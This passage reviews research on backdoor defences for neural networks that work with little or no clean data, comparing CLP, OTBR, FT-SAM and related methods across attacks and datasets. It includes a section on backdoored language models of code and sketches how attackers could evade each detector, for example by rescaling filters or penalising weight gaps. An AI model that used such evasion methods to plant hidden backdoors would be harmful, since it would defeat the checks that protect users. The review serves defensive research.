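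On other datasets, neither method always had the lower ASR, but Clean and Compact kept similar or higher accuracy. On GTSRB, the mean ASR was 2.22% for Clean and Compact and 8.08% for CLP, with almost equal accuracy. On CIFAR-100, CLP had the lower mean ASR, 2.29% against 3.55%, but its accuracy fell from 70.05% to 51.37%, while Clean and Compact kept 67.06%. CLP removes less than a tenth of each layer at $u=3$, so such a large loss again raises the question of how its threshold was set.

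Phan and colleagues also compared the methods on ResNet-34, VGG-19 and MobileNetV2, a small network for phones. Clean and Compact kept more accuracy on all three. But two pairs of CLP results on CIFAR-10 are identical to two decimal places for different architectures. Both architectures have 83.61% and 0.58% in one pair, and 85.64% and 2.12% in the other. At least some of these results are probably copying errors.

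Adding the repair stage to CLP lowered its mean accuracy over the four attacks in the table from about 89% to 76%. Phan and colleagues suspect this is because CLP prunes the batch normalisation parameters, which the repair stage needs for generating images and for fine-tuning. Whether CLP prunes these parameters depends on the implementation, so a version that leaves them in place might benefit from the repair.

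The two methods differ most in compression. At a quarter of its original size, ResNet-18 averaged 91.2% accuracy and 2.1% ASR over eight attacks, and it ran 1.83 times as fast. A CLP network pruned to half its size did no better than guessing for nearly every attack, but Zheng and colleagues did not intend CLP for compression.

Finally, Phan and colleagues tested Clean and Compact against an attacker who knows the defence and applies its scaling step after every training epoch, so the backdoor has to form without the top components. The defence still brought the ASR below 4% for all four attacks they tried, but they don't report the ASR of these adapted backdoors before the defence.

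They chose this attack on the grounds that an attacker can't control the normalised singular values directly, since these aren't differentiable. That claim is too strong, because singular values have derivatives wherever they are distinct, and training can hold down a convolution's largest singular value, as it did in the ResNet-18 with clipped convolutions. An attack that penalised large singular values during training would be a harder test.

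### The norm of a channel's weights

The simplest statistic is the length of a channel's filter, which without batch normalisation lies between CLP's channel score and the channel's true norm.

The best-known evidence for weight norms as a signal comes from Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization*. They plotted each channel's weight norm against its trigger-activated change (TAC) in networks backdoored with ten different attacks, and describe the two as highly correlated. The comparable plot for CLP covers only BadNets, and neither paper gives a correlation coefficient. In both cases, some of the correlation would appear without a backdoor.

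FT-SAM uses the finding to repair backdoored networks rather than to detect them, and it needs clean images. After 100 epochs of ordinary fine-tuning on 5% of the CIFAR-10 training data, the ASR of a Blended backdoor had only fallen from 97.71% to 82.22%. The network already classified the clean images well, so the gradients were tiny and the weights barely moved. The gradients were also no larger for the trigger channels than for the others.

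FT-SAM makes the weights move by looking for the worst nearby setting of them. At each step it finds the small change $\epsilon$ that raises the loss on clean images most, computes the gradient at the changed weights, and applies that gradient to the original weights. The objective is

$$\min_w\;\max_{\|T_w^{-1}\epsilon\|_2\le\rho}\;L(w+\epsilon),$$

where $T_w$ is a diagonal matrix of the weights' absolute values and $\rho$ sets the size of the change. Dividing by $T_w$ gives large weights more room to move. If two weights have the same gradient and one is twice as large, its change is four times as large. Channels with large norms therefore get the biggest disturbance, and in the experiments their norms shrank most.

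Across ten attacks on CIFAR-10, plain fine-tuning with 5% clean data left a mean ASR of 38.81%, while FT-SAM left 2.47% with no loss of mean accuracy. With only 1% clean data, no attack kept an ASR above 4.64%. On Tiny ImageNet the mean ASR was 1.16%, but accuracy fell by about four points. These are good results for a defence with clean images. They are weaker evidence for the norm as a signal when a defender has no clean images, because FT-SAM never selects channels by norm alone, and the clean images limit the damage when it disturbs a useful channel.

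### Size compared with usefulness

A large norm could mean that a channel detects the trigger or that it contributes a lot to normal classification. To tell the two apart, Li, Jiang and Yi (2024), in *Magnitude-based Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense*, measure how much pruning each filter raises the loss on clean images.

Weight decay, a penalty on large weights that most training includes, tends to shrink filters that contribute little. A large filter should therefore matter for clean images. A trigger filter is large because it serves the backdoor, even if it matters little for clean images. In networks with six different backdoors, most trigger filters had larger norms than clean filters whose removal raised the clean loss by the same amount. Some filters served both the backdoor and clean classification.

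The main step of their method gives every filter a mask between 0 and 1 and minimises

$$L_{\text{clean}}(m)+\lambda\sum_k\|W_k\|_2\,m_k .$$

Keeping a filter adds a penalty of $\lambda$ times its norm to the objective. At their setting of $\lambda=0.0005$, the penalty is 0.002 for a filter of norm 4 and 0.0005 for a filter of norm 1. If removing either filter would raise the clean loss by only 0.001, the optimiser drives the first filter's mask towards zero and keeps the second filter.

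This was enough for BadNets and WaNet but not for DFST or for LIRA, an attack that learns an imperceptible trigger. Li and colleagues found that the trigger filters in those networks may have small norms, so they look like filters that do nothing. The researchers therefore first train the network to do badly on clean images while shrinking its weights. The clean filters shrink faster, which makes the trigger filters easier to identify. Lin and colleagues do something similar with random noise instead of clean images. Li and colleagues also use another optimisation to protect the filters that clean accuracy depends on most.

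The method needs clean images to both detect and repair backdoors. To detect a backdoor, it ranks the filters by norm and by usefulness, and checks how well the rankings agree before and after training on clean images. The agreement mostly disappears if the network is backdoored but remains if it is clean. Li and colleagues report 98% detection accuracy across six attacks. For repair, they used 1% of the training data and pruned 30 filters per network.

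Across ten attacks on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, the mean ASR after the repair was 4.03%, compared with 21.41% for CLP. DFST was the hardest attack to remove, with an ASR of 20.40% after the repair. The repair also struggled when few images were poisoned. With 250 poisoned images, it reduced the ASR of an all-to-all BadNets attack only from 63.51% to 44.38%.

Li and colleagues also provide a third measurement of how much accuracy CLP loses. On the six attacks that Phan and colleagues used, it lost 1.49 points, less than the 1.92 points that Clean and Compact lost in its own paper. Li and colleagues tuned each defence for its best result, which a defender without images can't do, so their figure probably understates CLP's loss. But it suggests that the large accuracy gap in the head-to-head comparison came at least partly from the setup.

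### Trojan signatures in the final layer

*Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights* (Fields, Samragh and colleagues, 2021) looks for a backdoor, or "trojan", only in the final layer, which has one row of weights per class. The test needs no images. It detects a backdoor and points to its target class, but doesn't repair the network.

The idea comes from how training updates the rows. Let $z$ be the features that enter the final layer for one image. After a ReLU, none of them is negative. A training step with learning rate $\eta$ changes the row of class $i$ by

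$$\eta\,(y_i-\hat y_i)\,z,$$

where $y_i$ is 1 if the image has label $i$ and 0 otherwise, and $\hat y_i$ is the probability the network gives to that class. The bracket is positive only for images with label $i$, so the row adds up the features of its own class and subtracts those of the others. In a poisoned training set, images from every class carry the target label once they have the trigger. The target's row adds up features from all of them, so its average weight should be unusually high.

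To test for this, Fields and colleagues average each row, sort the averages and compute Dixon's Q, the gap between the highest and the second highest divided by the range. Suppose seven of a network's eight classes have averages from −0.02 to 0.01 and the eighth has 0.05. Then $Q=0.04/0.07\approx0.57$, which is above 0.468, the threshold for an outlier among eight classes at 90% confidence.

Fields and colleagues tested 174 backdoored and 502 clean networks from TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme. For triggers that were small coloured polygons, a threshold of 0.38 missed 2% of backdoored networks and wrongly flagged 3.8% of clean ones. The other triggers were Instagram filters, which change the whole image. The text of the paper reports that a threshold of 0.3 missed 2% of the networks with filter triggers at a 9% false-alarm rate, but the table lists 16.3% missed at that rate.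 At a 4% false-alarm rate, the method missed 19.7%. The paper's headline figure of 98% detection with under 4% false alarms therefore holds only for the polygons.

On GTSRB, the test separated 40 backdoored networks from 20 clean ones without error. It failed on an age classifier with a Trojan backdoor, where the attack raised the target's average from an unusually low starting point. An attacker who knows the test can also evade it by penalising the gap between rows during training. In the GTSRB experiments, the penalty lowered clean accuracy from 97.6% to 95.8% and ASR from 99.1% to 98.3%, and left an odd cluster of small negative weights in the target's row.

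The argument assumes a single target class. In an all-to-all attack, every row gains features from one extra class, so no row should stand out.

It also requires non-negative features, as the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) repeats. This may be why the signature didn't carry over to language models of code. *On Trojan Signatures in Large Language Models of Code* (Hussain, Rabin and Alipour, 2024) examined backdoored models that decide whether a program has a defect or whether two programs are clones. The triggers were harmless changes to the code, such as a line with no effect. The weights of the target class showed no shift, even when Hussain and colleagues froze everything except the classifier so that the backdoor had to form there.

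They suggest that larger models spread the backdoor over more weights and that code triggers need smaller changes. They don't discuss that features in transformer language models can usually be negative. Their tasks also have only two classes. With two rows, Dixon's Q is always 1, so the original test couldn't have distinguished a backdoored model from a clean one, and they had to compare the weight distributions by eye.

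### What each signal misses

A layer with 100 channels and 1×1 filters shows how these signals can give different results. Each channel has weight 1 on its own input, and all gains are 1. An additional input, number 101, is 1 when the trigger is present and 0 otherwise. In the first three rows of the table, the attacker has changed the layer so that the trigger changes its output by a vector of length 4. In the last row, a harmless channel has a very large weight on a useful feature.

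| Change to the layer | Highest channel score | Longest filter | Largest singular value |
|---|---|---|---|
| One channel reads input 101 with weight 4 | 4.12 | 4.12 | 4.12 |
| One channel reads input 101 with weight 0.8 and its own with 0.6, and has a gain of 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| All 100 channels read input 101 with weight 0.4 | 1.08 (all equal) | 1.08 (all equal) | 4.12 |
| One harmless channel reads its own input with weight 4.12 | 4.12 | 4.12 | 4.12 |

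CLP misses the shared backdoor because no channel differs from its neighbours. The backdoor shows up in the singular values because 100 small weights on the same input add up to one strong component. The scaling rule in Phan and colleagues' text cuts the response to the trigger from 4 to about 0.65. It also removes 84% of any ordinary signal that is the same in all 100 channels, but does not change the other 99 directions.

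When a channel's strength comes from its batch normalisation gain, only CLP detects it, because filter norms and singular values are computed without batch normalisation. The result of the final-layer test would depend on how training had changed the classifier, not on any of these quantities.

All three statistics are the same for the single trigger channel in the first row and the harmless channel in the last. To tell them apart, a defender has to measure how much each channel contributes to classifying clean images, as Li and colleagues do, and therefore needs some clean images.

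## Weight changes when the model is trained on noise

A defender has to run the network on some input to learn what a channel does, not only how large its weights are. Lin and colleagues use random noise in their method, Optimal Transport-based Backdoor Repairing (OTBR). The defender trains the backdoored network for a few steps to do worse on noise and prunes the channels whose weights change most. Pruning lowers accuracy a lot, so the defender then averages the pruned network with the backdoored one to recover some of it.

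### Unlearning and neuron weight change

Ordinary training adjusts the weights to lower the loss, which is high when the network gives the correct label a low probability. Unlearning adjusts them to raise it. A channel's neuron weight change (NWC) is the total distance its weights move during unlearning:

$$\text{NWC}_k=\sum_i\left|w^{\text{after}}_{k,i}-w^{\text{before}}_{k,i}\right|.$$

If unlearning turns a filter with weights 0.5, −0.2 and 0.1 into one with weights 0.7, −0.3 and 0.1, its NWC is 0.3.

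Lin, Liu and colleagues (2024) introduced NWC for defenders with clean images in *Unveiling and Mitigating Backdoor Vulnerabilities based on Unlearning Weight Changes*. They unlearned backdoored networks on clean images until accuracy fell to about 10%, and separately on triggered images until the attack success rate (ASR) fell to about 10%. For four attacks, the channels in the last convolutional layer that changed most during clean unlearning also tended to change most during triggered unlearning. Unlearning on triggered images targets the backdoor directly, so it shows which channels the backdoor uses. The correlation lets a defender look for those channels without knowing the trigger.

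The NWC ranking of channels overlapped with the ranking by trigger-activated change (TAC) more than the CLP ranking did, whatever share of the channels was selected. It also overlapped with TAC more than the rankings from fine-pruning, adversarial neuron pruning (ANP) and reconstructive neuron pruning did.

OTBR replaces the clean images with noise, giving each image random pixel values between 0 and 1 and a random label. With 20 steps of 256 images, the defender needs 5,120 noise images, which are easy to generate. Lin and colleagues use 32×32 noise even for networks trained on the 64×64 images of Tiny ImageNet.

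They found that NWC on noise also correlates positively with NWC on triggered images. Their evidence is a plot of the last convolutional layer for two attacks, BadNets and Blended, without a correlation coefficient. Some of the correlation may be unrelated to the backdoor, because a channel that strongly influences the output tends to change a lot under any loss.

### Why noise might expose a backdoor

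Random labels contain no information about the images, so it isn't obvious what the network unlearns. If a network with $K$ classes gives class $j$ the probability $p_j$, its average loss over random labels is

$$-\frac1K\sum_{j=1}^{K}\log p_j.$$

When noise images are given random labels, the average cross-entropy loss is lowest if the network gives all classes the same probability. With ten classes this minimum is 2.30, while a network that gives one class 91% and the others 1% each has a loss of 4.15. Unlearning on noise therefore pushes the network towards extreme predictions. Because a backdoor can already move any image into a single class, strengthening it may be one of the easiest ways to raise the loss.

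Lin and colleagues offer a different explanation, based on how accuracy and ASR change during unlearning. In the first few steps, unlearning on noise lowers both, while unlearning on clean images lowers only accuracy. After more steps, both end with low accuracy and high ASR. They infer that the weights must change in similar ways. This is weak evidence, because any network that collapses to always predicting the target class shows the same pattern, whichever weights caused it.

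Researchers also disagree about what clean unlearning does to trigger channels. In the earlier work on NWC, unlearning raised the channels' activations on triggered images and hardly changed those on clean images. *Unified Neural Backdoor Removal with Only Few Clean Samples* (2024) also describes backdoor neurons becoming more active. But in an example from *Reconstructive Neuron Pruning for Backdoor Defense* (2023), unlearning weakened the clean features of a ResNet-18 and left the backdoor feature almost unchanged. All three accounts are consistent with a high ASR after unlearning, but the last gives no reason to expect the trigger channels' weights to change most.

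### What a gradient measures

CLP computes its score from the stored weights. NWC needs noise inputs, gradients and several training steps, so it measures how the network responds to training.

A single step on one noise image shows the difference. In a fully connected layer, channel $k$ computes $z_k=w_k\cdot h$, where $h$ is the layer's input. With learning rate $\eta$, one step changes the channel's weights by a total of

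$$\eta\,\left|\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_k}\right|\,\|h\|_1,$$

where $\|h\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values in $h$. Every channel in the layer receives the same $h$, so the channels differ only in the middle factor, which is how strongly the loss reacts to the channel's output. If the loss is ten times as sensitive to one channel as to another, the first channel's weights move ten times as far.

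That factor depends on the weights applied after the channel, which CLP's score leaves out. A channel with no influence on the output has an NWC of zero, however large its weights are. But the weight change in the first step doesn't measure how strongly the channel reacts to a small change in the input, as CLP tries to. The formula is exact only for one image and one step, but it shows why the two methods can select different channels.

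NWC can also miss trigger channels. If a channel's output is negative for every noise image, ReLU sets it to zero and no gradient reaches the channel's weights. This might happen with a filter that detects one precise pattern.

An attacker could also hide a channel by multiplying its filter by 10, along with the stored mean and standard deviation in the batch normalisation that follows. This leaves the channel's output and CLP score practically unchanged, but it makes the gradient on the filter ten times smaller, so the channel's NWC after one step falls to about a tenth. Lin and colleagues don't test an attacker who knows the defence.

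### What pruning alone does

After unlearning, the defender returns to the original backdoored network, prunes the 5% of channels with the highest NWC, and discards the unlearned copy.

Lin and colleagues rank the NWCs of all layers together, without limiting how many channels a single layer can lose. Pruning 5% of a network with 4,800 channels removes 240, which could be almost half of a 512-channel layer. Because NWC is a sum over a filter's weights, it also tends to be larger in deep layers, where a 3×3 filter with 512 input channels has 4,608 weights, compared with 576 for one with 64 input channels. Both effects could make this pruning more destructive than CLP, which removes less than a tenth of any layer at its default threshold.

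Pruning alone removed the backdoor in all four attacks with reported pruning-only results, but the classifier often became useless. One of the four, LF, uses a smooth, low-frequency trigger.

| Attack (CIFAR-10) | No defence: ACC / ASR (%) | Pruning only: ACC / ASR (%) | Plain average: ACC / ASR (%) | OTBR: ACC / ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 91.32 / 95.03 | 84.98 / 1.56 | 91.30 / 81.13 | 90.11 / 1.08 |
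| Blended | 93.47 / 99.92 | 69.08 / 4.71 | 92.06 / 16.76 | 92.01 / 1.64 |
| LF | 93.19 / 99.28 | 54.15 / 0.83 | 90.97 / 60.40 | 87.68 / 9.69 |
| Sample-specific | 92.88 / 97.86 | 40.58 / 0.02 | 89.84 / 40.57 | 85.27 / 9.54 |

Pruning also reduced accuracy in the earlier work, which used clean images. Zeroing the channels with the highest NWC until the ASR was nearly zero left accuracies between 69.53% and 76.41% for the same four attacks. Zeroing only the most-changed weights within those channels raised accuracy to between 80.94% and 83.10%. Fine-tuning on 5% of the training data then brought accuracy back to about 91%, but ordinary fine-tuning also restored some of the backdoor, with ASRs of up to 7.6%. Adding a penalty on large gradients kept the ASR below 3%.

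A defender without images can't fine-tune in this way. They can recover the lost accuracy only from the backdoored network, which still classifies ordinary images well. Averaging the weights of the two networks combines them without any data, but a plain average brings back much of the backdoor. As the table shows, two of the four attacks kept an ASR above 60%.

### Optimal transport with two neurons

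OTBR rearranges the pruned network's channels before averaging. It uses optimal transport, a method for finding the cheapest way to move a quantity from one set of places to another. The sources here are the pruned network's channels in one layer, and the destinations are the channel positions in the backdoored network. If source $i$ supplies an amount $\alpha_i$, destination $j$ needs $\beta_j$, and moving one unit between them costs $C_{ij}$, the plan $T$ minimises

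$$\sum_{i,j}T_{ij}C_{ij}\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_jT_{ij}=\alpha_i,\quad\sum_iT_{ij}=\beta_j .$$

Every source supplies the same amount, and each destination receives an amount proportional to its NWC. The cost is the distance between the two channels' weights. The example below uses the squared distance, which gives the same plan.

Suppose a layer has two channels. Channel A does ordinary work and has weights (1, 0). Channel B detects the trigger and has weights (0, 4), and its NWC is three times that of A. Pruning sets B to (0, 0). Each source then supplies 1/2, while position A needs 1/4 and position B needs 3/4. The cheapest plan is:

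| Source in the pruned network | Sent to position A | Sent to position B |
|---|---|---|
| A, weights (1, 0) | 1/4 at cost 0 | 1/4 at cost 17 |
| B, weights (0, 0) | 0 at cost 1 | 1/2 at cost 16 |

The new weights at each position are the average of what arrives there, weighted by amount. Position A receives only A, so it keeps (1, 0). Position B receives one part of A and two parts of the empty channel, which gives (1/3, 0). The last step mixes this network with the backdoored one:

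$$\theta^*=\lambda\,\tilde\theta_{\text{pruned}}+(1-\lambda)\,\theta_{\text{backdoored}}.$$

With $\lambda=0.5$, position B ends up with (1/6, 2). Its response to the trigger has halved, and it now performs a small part of A's function.

A plain average would also halve the trigger weight, to (0, 2), so this example doesn't show why transport works so much better. One likely reason is that transport also weakens trigger channels that pruning has missed. If channel B had escaped pruning, a plain average would leave it at (0, 4), because both networks would have the same weights there. With transport, channel B still wouldn't be enough to fill position B, so some of A would be mixed in, giving (1/3, 2.67) before averaging and (1/6, 3.33) after. In a layer with hundreds of channels, position B would combine weights from many more of them.

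The two networks also have to match between layers, so when OTBR rearranges the channels in one layer, it applies the same plan to the next layer's incoming weights. It starts at the first layer that lost a channel and works towards the output.

The gain depends on using NWC to set the amounts. When Lin and colleagues gave the destinations equal or random amounts instead, the defence no longer worked consistently across six attacks. In the two-channel example, equal amounts leave every channel in place, so the result is the plain average.

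### Seven attacks on three datasets

Lin and colleagues tested OTBR against CLP and five defences that were given at most 5% clean data. They used PreAct-ResNet18, a variant of ResNet-18 that puts batch normalisation and ReLU before each convolution, and poisoned 10% of the training images. They ran seven attacks on CIFAR-10, five of them on Tiny ImageNet and four on CIFAR-100.

| Dataset and attack | No defence: ACC / ASR (%) | CLP: ACC / ASR (%) | OTBR: ACC / ASR (%) |
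|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, BadNets | 91.32 / 95.03 | 90.06 / 77.50 | 90.11 / 1.08 |
| CIFAR-10, Blended | 93.47 / 99.92 | 91.32 / 99.74 | 92.01 / 1.64 |
| CIFAR-10, input-aware | 90.67 / 98.26 | 90.30 / 2.17 | 86.52 / 0.37 |
| CIFAR-10, sample-specific | 92.88 / 97.86 | 91.38 / 68.13 | 85.27 / 9.54 |
| CIFAR-10, Trojan | 93.42 / 100.00 | 92.98 / 100.00 | 90.62 / 7.50 |
| CIFAR-10, WaNet | 91.25 / 89.73 | 81.91 / 78.42 | 88.12 / 10.93 |
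| CIFAR-10, LF | 93.19 / 99.28 | 92.84 / 99.18 | 87.68 / 9.69 |
| **CIFAR-10, mean of 7** | 92.31 / 97.15 | 90.11 / 75.02 | 88.62 / 5.82 |
| **Tiny ImageNet, mean of 5** | 56.31 / 99.21 | 56.19 / 80.82 | 53.83 / 0.82 |
| **CIFAR-100, mean of 4** | 66.39 / 95.25 | 55.48 / 90.69 | 64.06 / 3.42 |

In the OTBR experiments, a defence counts as successful if it loses less than 10 points of accuracy and leaves an attack success rate (ASR) below 20%. OTBR succeeded in all 16 cases and CLP in two. ANP, the best of the defences that use clean data, succeeded in ten. The standard is generous, since a remaining ASR of 10.93% for WaNet and an accuracy loss of 7.61 points for the sample-specific attack both pass. On CIFAR-10, OTBR lost 3.69 points of accuracy on average, against 2.20 for CLP.

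CLP's results here are far worse than those Zheng and colleagues reported, and the architecture probably explains much of the gap. The earlier work on NWC suggests that CLP fails on these networks because it can only score a convolution together with its batch normalisation. The comparison is much closer on other architectures.

| Network and attack (CIFAR-10) | No defence: ACC / ASR (%) | CLP: ACC / ASR (%) | OTBR: ACC / ASR (%) |
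|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, BadNets | 91.72 / 94.80 | 91.49 / 9.02 | 84.64 / 8.07 |
| ResNet-18, input-aware | 91.75 / 92.96 | 91.28 / 1.66 | 91.06 / 2.20 |
| VGG-19, LF | 83.27 / 93.83 | 81.99 / 14.61 | 80.73 / 18.37 |
| VGG-19, Trojan | 91.57 / 100.00 | 90.56 / 99.70 | 88.06 / 0.11 |

CLP did better in three of these four cases, keeping more accuracy at a similar or lower ASR. OTBR's main advantage is that it never failed outright, as CLP did on the Trojan attack.

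OTBR also lowers accuracy when there is no backdoor to remove. With only 0.1% of CIFAR-10 images poisoned, the BadNets attack failed, and its ASR was 1.23% before any defence. OTBR still lowered accuracy from 93.61% to 90.83%. On Tiny ImageNet with 1% of images poisoned, OTBR removed the backdoor but lowered accuracy from 57.15% to 48.29%.

The default settings are $\lambda=0.5$ and a pruning share of 5%. On CIFAR-10 with BadNets, any share from 5% to 25% worked, as did any $\lambda$ from 0.4 to 0.8. This is reassuring for a defender who can't tune the method, although the test covers only the simplest attack. OTBR takes about three seconds on a graphics card for a CIFAR-10 network.

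### Synthetic images instead of noise

Other defences for the same situation build images that can stand in for training data. In data-free distillation, a new network (the student) learns to copy the suspicious one (the teacher) on artificial images. Many methods generate images on which the two networks' outputs differ most. In *Revisiting Data-Free Knowledge Distillation with Poisoned Teachers*, Hong, Zeng and colleagues (2023) warn that this search can rediscover the trigger, because the outputs of a student that hasn't learned the backdoor differ sharply from its teacher's on a triggered image.

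They distilled CIFAR-10 teachers that contained ten different backdoors. None of the backdoors passed to the student when it learned from 10,000 clean images, but each of three data-free methods transferred between three and eight of them with an ASR above 90%. One of these methods used patches cut from a single unrelated picture, so the teacher's answers can pass on a backdoor even when no image contains the trigger. *DHBE* (2023) tries to prevent this by regularising the student against any possible backdoor while it learns.

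Model inversion instead reconstructs images that resemble the training data, and the defender uses these images for ordinary repair. The simplest version adjusts pixels until the network is confident of a class, which produces noise-like patterns. *Turning a Curse into a Blessing* (Chen, Zeng and colleagues, 2022) used such images to repair networks trained on GTSRB traffic signs. Averaged over eight attacks, accuracy fell to 63%, against 97% with real images. Noise-like images work poorly for fine-tuning because the network has to learn correct answers from them. OTBR uses noise only to produce gradients, and its accuracy comes from the backdoored network.

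Chen and colleagues got much better results by searching for images with a generator trained on other pictures, such as a different set of traffic signs. Mean accuracy was 93% and mean ASR was 7%, compared with 68% and 29% for CLP. They found no triggers in the images they reconstructed. But the generator needs real images from a related source, so unlike CLP, the method isn't strictly data-free.

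## Attacks that survive, and what pruning costs

CLP's designers ran its first tests, and the designers of rival defences ran most of the later ones. Xu and Koffas, however, had no reason to run CLP badly, because they were developing their own attack and wanted to show that twelve existing attacks fail against defences that work on a network's weights. They used the original CLP code with its default settings. They gave the competing defences clean images, amounting to 5% of the training set for fine-pruning and 1% for most of the others.

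### Twelve attacks on CIFAR-10

The networks are ResNet-18s trained with a default poisoning rate of 5%. The table compares CLP with two defences that need clean images: adversarial neuron pruning (ANP) and FT-SAM, the fine-tuning method that shrinks large weights.

| Attack | No defence: ACC / ASR (%) | CLP: ACC / ASR (%) | ANP: ACC / ASR (%) | FT-SAM: ACC / ASR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 93.13 / 100 | 88.99 / 49.02 | 91.60 / 1.06 | 92.01 / 2.84 |
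| Blended | 94.42 / 100 | 90.30 / 0.54 | 93.57 / 0.33 | 92.52 / 1.73 |
| WaNet | 93.60 / 99.37 | 91.53 / 2.12 | 91.08 / 0.49 | 90.89 / 1.03 |
| Input-aware | 92.88 / 97.10 | 92.24 / 0.74 | 92.84 / 0.71 | 92.18 / 2.87 |
| AdvDoor | 93.97 / 100 | 89.22 / 6.13 | 91.46 / 28.83 | 92.18 / 1.23 |
| Bpp | 94.19 / 99.93 | 93.37 / 1.89 | 92.96 / 2.97 | 91.38 / 1.00 |
| Label-consistent | 94.31 / 100 | 90.96 / 0.38 | 91.02 / 24.43 | 91.46 / 1.91 |
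| Narcissus | 93.58 / 99.64 | 93.19 / 97.82 | 89.76 / 49.18 | 91.76 / 23.98 |
| Adap-Blend | 92.74 / 99.67 | 92.49 / 99.62 | 86.48 / 67.73 | 91.23 / 22.40 |
| SSDT | 93.70 / 90.30 | 93.66 / 1.20 | 93.88 / 0.60 | 93.15 / 0.60 |
| DFST | 95.23 / 100 | 92.43 / 3.53 | 94.64 / 3.72 | 94.70 / 0.00 |
| DFBA | 88.99 / 100 | 88.96 / 9.57 | 88.96 / 9.55 | 86.03 / 5.24 |
| **Mean** | 93.4 / 98.8 | 91.4 / 22.7 | 91.5 / 15.8 | 91.6 / 5.4 |

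CLP brought the ASR below 10% for nine of the twelve attacks, a good result for a method that uses no images. On the label-consistent attack it did better than all eight defences that use clean data, and on AdvDoor only FT-SAM beat it. But Narcissus and Adap-Blend worked almost as well after pruning as before. None of the nine defences got the ASR of Narcissus below 23%.

BadNets, the oldest and simplest attack, still succeeded about half the time after CLP. Xu and Koffas count an attack as resisting a defence only if its ASR stays above 60%, so by their standard CLP defeated BadNets, though a defender would probably disagree.

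Zheng and colleagues reported an ASR of 1.38% for BadNets on the same architecture and dataset, also with a 3×3 patch. Phan and colleagues got 3.29% and Lin and colleagues 9.02%, so the results from the four groups range from 1% to 49%. The lower poisoning rate doesn't explain the highest figure, because Zheng and colleagues also tested 5% poisoning and got an ASR of 6.42%. The training recipes also differ, since Zheng and colleagues trained for 150 epochs with a starting learning rate of 0.1, while Xu and Koffas trained for 200 epochs with a rate of 0.01. Nobody has tested whether the recipe changes how much the trigger channels stand out.

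Chance may also play a part, since each of these figures comes from a single network. After CLP, one variant of Xu and Koffas's own attack had an ASR of 100% at a poisoning rate of 5%, 40.83% at 1% and 97.03% at 0.5%. The poisoning rate itself does not obviously explain this pattern.

### Traffic signs and larger images

Xu and Koffas ran eight of the attacks on two other datasets. They used ResNet-18 again for GTSRB, which has 43 classes of traffic sign. For ImageNet200, a random choice of 200 ImageNet classes with images of 224×224 pixels, they used InceptionNeXt-Small, a newer network with larger convolution filters. Differences in results between the datasets may therefore be due to the network.

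| Attack | GTSRB, no defence: ACC / ASR (%) | GTSRB, CLP | GTSRB, FT-SAM | ImageNet200, no defence: ACC / ASR (%) | ImageNet200, CLP | ImageNet200, FT-SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 97.19 / 100 | 96.38 / 0.47 | 95.57 / 0.48 | 80.65 / 91.03 | 70.74 / 64.86 | 79.89 / 2.21 |
| Blended | 95.92 / 100 | 93.21 / 0.00 | 93.36 / 0.21 | 80.70 / 95.63 | 80.02 / 23.38 | 80.19 / 0.39 |
| WaNet | 98.69 / 99.77 | 90.14 / 18.14 | 92.18 / 0.45 | 81.24 / 99.97 | 77.18 / 99.78 | 80.41 / 0.66 |
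| Input-aware | 99.08 / 99.65 | 98.08 / 14.63 | 92.72 / 0.10 | 79.74 / 99.98 | 76.97 / 84.49 | 75.49 / 0.68 |
| AdvDoor | 95.80 / 99.99 | 90.09 / 66.39 | 93.94 / 32.26 | 80.72 / 100 | 77.90 / 100 | 79.52 / 98.90 |
| Bpp | 98.69 / 99.93 | 97.16 / 2.29 | 91.27 / 0.00 | 81.36 / 92.74 | 80.10 / 2.34 | 79.37 / 1.05 |
| Narcissus | 95.60 / 97.18 | 93.99 / 97.60 | 93.61 / 54.55 | 81.73 / 81.28 | 80.99 / 86.37 | 80.00 / 83.37 |
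| SSDT | 96.02 / 77.78 | 94.65 / 19.31 | 93.11 / 0.00 | 75.45 / 100 | 76.02 / 94.00 | 78.19 / 76.00 |
| **Mean** | 97.1 / 96.8 | 94.2 / 27.4 | 93.2 / 11.0 | 80.2 / 95.1 | 77.5 / 69.4 | 79.1 / 32.9 |

On GTSRB, CLP reduced the attack success rate to below 10% for three of the eight attacks and to below 20% for three more. On ImageNet200, it got only Bpp below 10%. FT-SAM did much better on both datasets, although AdvDoor, Narcissus and SSDT also withstood it on ImageNet200. The SSDT figures on ImageNet200 are rough because the attack works only on images from chosen classes, and each class has 50 test images.

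Pruning removes BadNets almost perfectly on GTSRB, so the 49.02% on CIFAR-10 can't be a general weakness against patches. The larger dataset can't be the whole problem either, because Zheng and colleagues reduced the mean ASR to 1.89% on Tiny ImageNet, which also has 200 classes.

A separate test suggests that CLP's success depends heavily on the architecture. Xu and Koffas trained an InceptionNeXt on CIFAR-10 with a faint perturbation as the trigger. CLP lowered the ASR only from 96.81% to 96.57%, and accuracy by 0.09 points. On ResNet-18, CLP could defend against the same kind of attack. The ImageNet200 column is therefore weak evidence of how CLP would do on a ResNet trained on those images.

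### Triggers that borrow ordinary features

Narcissus and AdvDoor use triggers that suit the target class rather than arbitrary patterns. Such a trigger may act mostly on channels that already recognise that class. If the target is "bird", these could be channels that respond to feathers and beaks. The channels would have ordinary norms and the trigger's change would merely be well aligned with them, a case that CLP's score can't detect. Pruning these channels would also make the network worse at recognising birds.

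Xu and Koffas speculate along these lines about why some triggers survive, but the evidence is mixed. Narcissus survived CLP on all three datasets, as the explanation predicts. AdvDoor survived on ImageNet200 and mostly survived on GTSRB, but CLP reduced its success rate to 6.13% on CIFAR-10. The trigger could change each pixel twice as much on GTSRB as on CIFAR-10, so those two tests differed in more than the dataset.

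A test with the same mask method as in *BAN* measured how prominent each backdoor's features are in the last hidden layer. The features of AdvDoor, Narcissus and Adap-Blend were among the least prominent, and those of WaNet, the input-aware attack and Bpp were the most prominent. This ranking fits the CIFAR-10 results well but the ImageNet200 results badly, because WaNet and the input-aware attack both survived on ImageNet200.

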